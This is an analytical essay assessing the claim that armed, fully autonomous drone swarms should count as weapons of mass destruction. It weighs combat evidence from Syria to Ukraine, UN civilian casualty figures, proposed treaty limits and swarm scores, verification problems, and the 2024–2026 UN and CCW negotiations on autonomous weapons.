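In 2020, Kallenborn could find only one mass drone attack. In January 2018, 13 drones made of plywood and tape attacked two Russian bases in Syria. Russia said it had stopped all of them and nobody was hurt. The Free Alawite Movement, which claimed responsibility, said it had destroyed an expensive missile launcher, but Kallenborn found no evidence for this.

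Azerbaijan's drones destroyed 144 tanks in its war with Armenia in the autumn of 2020, according to the open-source count that Kallenborn cites. Verbruggen said in February 2021 that no true swarm had yet fought anywhere, though many journalists thought swarms had fought in that war. She said that pilots or preset programs directed the drones in attacks like Azerbaijan's, and that the drones neither communicated with one another nor adapted to their surroundings. She said this was also true of a Turkish attack on a Syrian convoy that the media had called a swarm, and probably true of the attacks by Yemeni rebels in 2019.

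In a controlled test in December 2020, the US military's Golden Horde programme used only two cooperating weapons. They chose between behaviours that people had written in advance, and they bombed the wrong target. Verbruggen also pointed out that a cheap drone has little room for batteries, processors, sensors and radios. This is a problem for the estimate of 39,000, which requires drones cheap enough to buy in tens of thousands and capable enough to coordinate.

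Russell agreed about the state of the technology. In the Future of Life Institute podcast, recorded the same month, he said he knew of demonstrations with up to about 250 drones, but none in which 10,000 acted as a cohesive unit. He thought a large, well-funded project could produce such a swarm in less than two years.

Three months later, in May 2021, Israeli forces reportedly used a swarm of small drones over Gaza to find and attack Hamas fighters. Press accounts presented this as the first use of a drone swarm in combat. If they are right, Verbruggen's statement that no swarm had been used in combat was out of date within months. The accounts described drones that worked together but did not establish that they selected targets without human involvement. They also attributed no specific number of deaths to the swarm, so Kallenborn's estimate still had no casualty figures to support it.

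The war in Ukraine has involved far more drones, but few clearly operate as swarms. According to Choussat, people still steer most small attack drones there, by radio or through a fibre-optic cable. Long-range Shahed drones follow fixed paths. In Kallenborn's terms, these are drones en masse rather than swarms, and people choose the targets. Some Ukrainian units hand more of the work to software. "You set the target and they do the rest," an officer says in *Autonomous Systems Wage War*, but a person still chooses the target.

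The Russian drone that struck Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 apparently chose its own target, but it had no antenna and so could not have exchanged information with other drones. None of these cases shows a large group of armed drones that both communicated with each other and selected their own targets. Choussat, who takes the danger seriously, wrote that same month that autonomous teamwork in battle remained especially difficult.

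### Civilian deaths in Ukraine

The war does show what large numbers of drones do when people direct them. The UN's human rights monitors in Ukraine count civilian casualties by type of weapon, and UN Ukraine's *2025 deadliest year for civilians in Ukraine since 2022* (2026) gives these verified totals:

| Weapon | Killed, 2024 | Killed, 2025 | Injured, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-range drones | 226 | 577 | 3,288 |
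| Long-range drones and missiles | 531 | 682 | 4,443 |

Ukrinform's *UN confirms over 15,000 civilian deaths in Ukraine* reports a later, slightly higher count of 686 deaths from long-range weapons in 2025. The monitors do not count deaths from long-range drones and missiles separately.

The toll rose again in 2026. UN Ukraine's *Civilian Casualties Soar in Ukraine in the First Half of 2026* (2026) records 1,396 civilians killed by all weapons in those six months. Casualties from long-range weapons were 60 percent higher than in the same period of 2025. In June, short-range drones killed and injured more civilians than in any month since the invasion began. From February 2022 to the end of June 2026, UN monitors verified 16,431 civilian deaths from all weapons. The true number is higher, but the verified total is less than half the number of people Kallenborn thought one swarm could kill.

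The UN totals don't include the number of drones launched, which is needed to calculate deaths per drone, but both figures are available for one raid. On 13 and 14 May 2026, Russia launched more than 1,500 drones and missiles at Kyiv and eight regions, killing 27 civilians and injuring at least 83 (Gwara Media, 2026). That is at most about one death for every 56 weapons, whereas Kallenborn assumes one death per drone. At the rate of the May raid, 39,000 weapons would kill about 700 people, and killing 39,000 people would take more than two million weapons.

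Other raids have also killed tens of people rather than thousands. The deadliest long-range attack of 2025, on Ternopil, killed at least 38. Several large attacks that year involved more than 500 missiles and long-range drones (UN Ukraine, 2025).

These raids are only roughly comparable to Kallenborn's swarm. Ukraine has had years to build air defences and warn its people, so the same weapons might kill many more in an unprepared city. Russia also aimed many of them at power stations and other infrastructure, and a drone that hits a transformer may kill nobody. Both differences make the raids look less deadly than an attack on people would be. But missiles and long-range drones also carry far more explosive than a hand grenade, and one of them can kill many people in an apartment block.

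Short-range drones are closer to what Kallenborn had in mind, since each carries a small charge and can follow one person. Kyiv Independent's *Russia's short-range drone strikes cause over 3,000 civilian casualties in Ukraine* describes a UN bulletin on operators who deliberately attacked people on bicycles, in private cars and in marked ambulances. An AFADS might use software to carry out the same kind of attack. The operators' success rate would be the best available test of his assumption, but there is no public count of their flights against civilians. Dividing civilian deaths by all short-range flights would badly understate how lethal the drones are, because most of them attack soldiers. Choussat attributes 80 percent of the war's casualties to drone strikes.

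### Choussat's case and the replies to it

Choussat thinks such statistics will soon be a poor guide. In July 2026 he argued that drones for indiscriminate mass killing need no fundamentally new technology. Small airframes, software that tracks people, and drones that can navigate buildings all exist separately, and he sees combining them cheaply as the main work left. An attacker who kills at random does not need the target recognition that armies still lack.

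He also expects more drones to get through, because autonomy defeats jamming, which has been the most important defence in Ukraine. Small drones are hard to detect on radar, and shooting one down often costs more than the drone did. Nets and microwave weapons can protect particular places but not a whole city. If he is right, the share of drones that get through could rise well above a quarter. However, he gives no figure for deaths per drone that gets through, and some of the deaths he fears would come later, if the continuing danger kept food and medical help from reaching people.

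The weapon Choussat describes need not be a swarm in Kallenborn's sense, because drones that attack anyone they find have little need to communicate. It is closer to the weapon that worried Russell. Choussat also disagrees with the 2020 study's account of deterrence. He thinks weak states would find such drones attractive because their effects would stay within one city, whereas a disease could spread back to the country that released it.

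Kallenborn is less certain about the timing than his main claim suggests. He calls the technology "already—or very nearly—ready" but allows that a cheap system may still be years away. The indoor drones he cites are built for reconnaissance and typically cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Demonstrating each ability separately also does not show that thousands of cheap drones would work together under fire.

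Readers who commented on the essay objected that someone who wants to kill people at random can already use a gun or a vehicle, which requires no engineers or secret testing. Few terrorist groups have had the skills for anything harder, as Kallenborn's account of Aum Shinrikyo also suggests. Choussat replied that such drones are attractive because they can threaten many people at once, which matters more to a government seeking a deterrent than to a lone attacker. On this view, the danger comes less from terrorists than from states, which have the factories and engineers to build such a force but must also take retaliation into account.

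## Proposed controls and what states have done since 2020

The Seabed Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty bar weapons of mass destruction from certain places, so both would apply to AFADS if the parties agreed that AFADS are WMD. In his 2020 study, Kallenborn also includes START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, but it expired in 2009 and he mentions only the other two in his later essays.

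Classifying armed drone swarms as WMD would have limited effect under the two treaties. The Seabed Treaty forbids states to place WMD on or under the ocean floor, but it exempts a coastal state within 12 nautical miles of its own shore and does not cover drones that swim above the bottom. The Outer Space Treaty forbids WMD in orbit, on the Moon and on other celestial bodies. States already may not test weapons of any kind on the Moon, so the label would matter mainly in orbit.

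Drones suit both places because they need no life support. Kallenborn still thinks states may have to accept the limits, since a state that abandoned either treaty to deploy swarms would also be free to put nuclear weapons there. In his Modern War Institute essay, he adds that keeping swarms off the seabed could protect nuclear forces at sea. But a swarm waiting for submarines fits his category poorly, because it would meet few civilians and so would be hard to call indiscriminate.

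### The Syria poll

The weapon of mass destruction label might also affect decisions to intervene in a war. Kallenborn cites a 2012 Washington Post poll, taken during the Syrian civil war, as evidence. In it, 17 percent of respondents thought the United States should be involved militarily. Support rose to 63 percent if the Syrian government were to use chemical weapons against its people, and to 70 percent if it were to lose control of those weapons.

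These answers show that the prospect of a chemical attack can change people's minds about a war. The pollsters did not ask about swarms, so the answers are little evidence of how people would react to them. Respondents may have been reacting to the thought of people choking on gas, whereas Kallenborn concedes that swarms kill by conventional means. The question was also hypothetical. In September 2013, after the US government had concluded that Syria had gassed its own people, a poll by the Post and ABC News found 36 percent in favour of missile strikes and 59 percent against. President Obama did not strike Syria, although he had drawn a "red line" at chemical weapons, but President Trump did so in 2017 and 2018.

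Kallenborn does not want governments to make such decisions on the label alone. In the Modern War Institute essay, he says that an attack on civilians by 10,000 drones might merit intervention, while an attack by two drones on a military base during a war probably should not. He also wants governments to consider sanctions. This is sensible, but governments would then be deciding by the size of the attack and who the victims were, which they could do without calling the weapon a WMD.

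### The dispute over the term

Some scholars would abandon the term "weapon of mass destruction". They object that it groups together weapons that work differently, vary enormously in the damage they do and need different policies. They also think it invites political abuse, citing mainly the Iraq War. The United States accused Iraq of hiding chemical and biological weapons, and critics argue that the public, hearing only "WMD", feared these weapons as if they were nuclear.

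Kallenborn answered the critics in July 2020. He agreed that a list such as CBRN is more precise than "weapons of mass destruction", but pointed out that it also groups unlike things together. Radiological weapons do little immediate harm, and a list based on physical properties puts an acid attack in the same class as a state's chemical arsenal. Respondents to the Syria poll favoured intervention when the pollsters named chemical weapons specifically, and he took this as evidence that the vaguer term had not misled them. That inference is weak because the pollsters did not ask another group the same question using the words "weapons of mass destruction".

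Kallenborn's main reply is that a list gives no rule for adding a new weapon, so only the idea of mass destruction lets analysts ask whether a new technology deserves the same treatment as the old ones. He is right about lists, but two American uses of the term suggest that it also lacks a firm rule for what to include.

The US federal criminal statute on WMD covers bombs, grenades and mines as well as chemical, biological and radiological weapons. Prosecutors used it to convict Dzhokhar Tsarnaev for the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, in which two pressure-cooker bombs killed three people. Under this statute, a terrorist who attacks with a grenade carried by a drone has used a WMD, even if the drone is not part of a swarm, does not choose its own target, and kills nobody.

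In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order designating illicit fentanyl a weapon of mass destruction. Fentanyl has killed far more Americans than drones have, but dealers sell it to customers and do not normally use it to attack anyone. Kallenborn's objection to definitions by effect applies here, since he did not want the term to cover everything that can kill thousands. A definition that lists types of weapons would have handled the case better, because it would cover fentanyl sprayed at a crowd as a chemical weapon and leave selling it as a drug offence.

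CBRN is harder to stretch than "weapon of mass destruction" because somebody has to claim that the new item is chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear. Kallenborn does say that CBRN is open to the same misuse, and he could answer that politicians can abuse any term. His argument establishes that governments need a test for new weapons, but not that they need the term "weapon of mass destruction", and the test he applies to swarms comes from his own analysis.

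His more practical reason for keeping the label is that arms control has worked unusually well for WMD. He counts 32 states outside the treaty banning landmines, including China, Russia and the United States. By contrast, all five permanent members of the Security Council have joined the main treaties on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. But each of those treaties covers a particular kind of weapon, and none depends on the term "WMD". Governments may also have found it easier to give up poison gas because it had limited military value, whereas they find drones extremely useful.

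### Kallenborn's proposals

In the Modern War Institute essay, Kallenborn asks the US government to declare that AFADS are WMD and that the two treaties cover them. He also wants it to consider making the organisations that already counter WMD responsible for countering AFADS. They would first try to stop such swarms from appearing and spreading, through treaties against their use, export controls and penalties for violators. He expects the State Department's nonproliferation bureau and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau to do much of this work.

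Export controls would have to focus on coordination software and the hardware that runs it, since anyone can buy a basic drone in a shop. Controlling the software may still be possible, because Kallenborn could find no commercial software for a true swarm when he wrote his study, although free software for flying many drones together already existed.

Kallenborn also proposed updating Security Council Resolution 1540, which since 2004 has required every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. The resolution already covers uncrewed systems specially designed to deliver such weapons. Because it specifies those three kinds of weapon, calling a swarm with ordinary explosives a WMD would not bring it under the resolution. The Council would have to adopt new wording, which any permanent member could veto.

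Kallenborn also proposes adding a category for swarms to the UN Register of Conventional Arms, to which governments voluntarily report weapons they import and export. This would make some sales visible, but not swarms that a state built for itself or assembled from civilian parts. The proposal also fits awkwardly with his argument that the most dangerous swarms are weapons of mass destruction, because the register is for conventional arms.

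In a 2021 essay for the Brookings Institution, Kallenborn looked to existing arms-control frameworks as models for governing autonomous weapons in general. States can borrow a method from the chemical weapons treaty, such as inspections, without classifying drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction.

### The 999-drone swarm

A treaty on swarms would need a threshold, and Kallenborn discusses one that restricts swarms of more than 1,000 drones. He acknowledges that states could evade it by building swarms of 999, but argues that the limit would still be worth having because an army can plan its defences more easily if it expects to face 999 drones than if it might face 10,000.

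A limit on swarm size works only if the enemy sends one swarm. Ten swarms of 999 contain 9,990 drones, and each is within the limit as long as it does not communicate with the others. Their owner could link them later by changing the software. The limit would therefore have to apply to all the armed drones a state owns or to all those it launches together, and a limit on launches can be checked only after an attack has begun.

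A limit on the number of drones also doesn't account for what they carry. To fix this, Kallenborn proposes a swarm score that would combine the number of armed drones with the type and size of their munitions. The simplest version would multiply the number of drones by the weight of explosive on each. An M67 grenade, the charge in his 1,000-drone baseline, contains about 0.184 kilograms of explosive.

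| Force | Total explosive | Under a limit of 1,000 drones |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 drones with one grenade's charge each | 368 kg | Banned |
| 999 drones with 5 kg each | 4,995 kg | Allowed |
| One 2,000-pound Mark 84 aircraft bomb | About 430 kg | Not covered |

The score covers the 999-drone swarm, which carries more than thirteen times as much explosive as the banned one. But it also rates the 2,000 small drones below a single aircraft bomb, although they could attack 2,000 people in different places and the bomb only one place. A useful score would have to account for the number of separate attacks as well as the total explosive. Negotiators would then have to agree on how many grenades equal one bomb, and each state would favour the formula that suited its own arsenal.

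### Autonomy that exists only in code

In the Modern War Institute essay, Kallenborn acknowledges that full autonomy is very difficult to verify because it "exists primarily in code". Inspectors can count drones and weigh explosives, but they cannot see whether a drone chooses its own targets. He suggests building weapons that work only after operators prove their identity, and sending permission to fire through a system isolated from the rest of the network, so that a fault or an intruder elsewhere could not trigger it. States could also share their methods for operating such weapons safely.

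These measures would help a government that wants to keep control of its own swarm, but they are less useful for reassuring a rival. An inspector might confirm that a drone requires an operator's approval, and the owner could install different software the next day. To prevent that, engineers would have to build the restriction into hardware that is hard to replace, and the owner would have to let foreign inspectors examine some of its most secret equipment.

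Evidence can emerge after an attack, as when investigators found no antenna on the Zaporizhzhia drone. They would not have this clue after a swarm attack, because the drones in a swarm need radios to communicate with one another. If investigators found a radio in the wreckage, they would still have to determine whether it had carried an operator's permission or only messages from other drones.

Frank Kendall, US Secretary of the Air Force from 2021 to 2025, argued more broadly in 2026 that states cannot enforce bans on autonomous weapons. The difficulty of inspecting code supports his argument, as does the history of the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention has no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme while a member. But even without reliable enforcement, a ban can deter companies from selling a weapon openly and give officers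 and engineers a reason to refuse to work on it. Whether that is enough depends on how much a state would lose by obeying while its enemy cheats, and it could lose a great deal by giving up drones, which armies use every day.

### Viveros Álvarez's legal version

Jimena Viveros Álvarez restated the thesis in legal terms in 2024. Kallenborn argues that AFADS are indiscriminate because they recognize targets poorly, whereas she argues that large swarms are indiscriminate because no operator can control them. Better recognition software would not answer her objection, because even if a swarm identified every tank correctly, its commander might still be unable to direct or stop it.

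Her version also avoids some of the problems over full autonomy. It still applies if an operator nominally approves attacks but cannot follow what thousands of drones are doing, whereas Kallenborn's definition may exclude such a swarm. Her reasoning depends heavily on what counts as control. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions prohibits weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. It doesn't require continuous control, so an ordinary shell is lawful if the gunner can aim it well enough beforehand, even though he cannot steer it after firing.

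If a large swarm reliably kept to limits its commander set before launch, its size alone would not make it indiscriminate. Viveros Álvarez's argument is strongest for a swarm whose drones change one another's behaviour in ways its designers cannot predict, because then the commander cannot be confident that any limit will hold.

### National policy and the United Nations

No state or treaty body appears to have classified armed drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which treats them as a problem of conventional arms. A general rule on autonomous weapons would still cover armed, fully autonomous drone swarms (AFADS), as Kallenborn noted in 2020, because they are all lethal autonomous weapon systems.

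American policy does not forbid an AFADS. The Defense Department's directive on autonomy, revised in January 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve each attack. It does create a bureaucratic obstacle, because senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces receive them.

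Most states at the United Nations want more than national policies. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2024) lists Belarus, North Korea and Russia as the only opponents and 15 states as abstaining, including China, India, Israel and Ukraine. The United States neither opposed it nor abstained. A year later, the Assembly adopted another resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. According to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, this resolution called on the CCW to finish the elements of an agreement with a view to future negotiations. In 2026 the campaign counted 163 states in favour of another resolution (*163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

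The Assembly has also addressed the use of AI with nuclear weapons, which are WMD by any definition. Its first resolution on AI in nuclear command urged nuclear-armed states to keep humans in ultimate control of the weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Such resolutions do not bind states, so supporters of a treaty still needed the CCW to agree.

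There, a group of experts had been working since 2024 on a "rolling text", a draft that the Dutch chair revised from session to session. The group's mandate was to "consider and formulate" the elements of an instrument, without deciding what kind of instrument it would be. In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the text was good enough to begin negotiations. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that a year later more than 70 states supported using the text to begin negotiations. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the 128 parties agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons on 5 September 2026.

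The treaty's review conference in Geneva that November was supposed to turn this work into negotiations. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that states begin negotiating. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). The CCW decides by consensus, so one objection was enough to block the proposal.

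Løvold (2026) gives the most detailed account of the bargaining in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, published by Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. By Thursday evening, someone had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", the words of the experts' existing mandate, which would have kept the talks at their existing stage. Supporters of a treaty then dropped their demand for a binding protocol and, at about two on Saturday morning, offered to negotiate an "instrument" that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By half past three, both were gone, and the text read "elaborate".

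On 21 November 2026, states agreed to draw up an instrument by 2028 but did not decide whether it would be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could also be viewed less favourably. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on a treaty to begin by the end of 2026. The agreement keeps all the major military powers in the talks, but each of them can still veto the result.

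Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be ready to start a new process outside the CCW. Supporters of a landmine ban did this in the 1990s and had a treaty by 1997. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could set strict rules without Russian or American consent. But it would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined, and both have the money and factories to build swarms on the scale Kallenborn describes.
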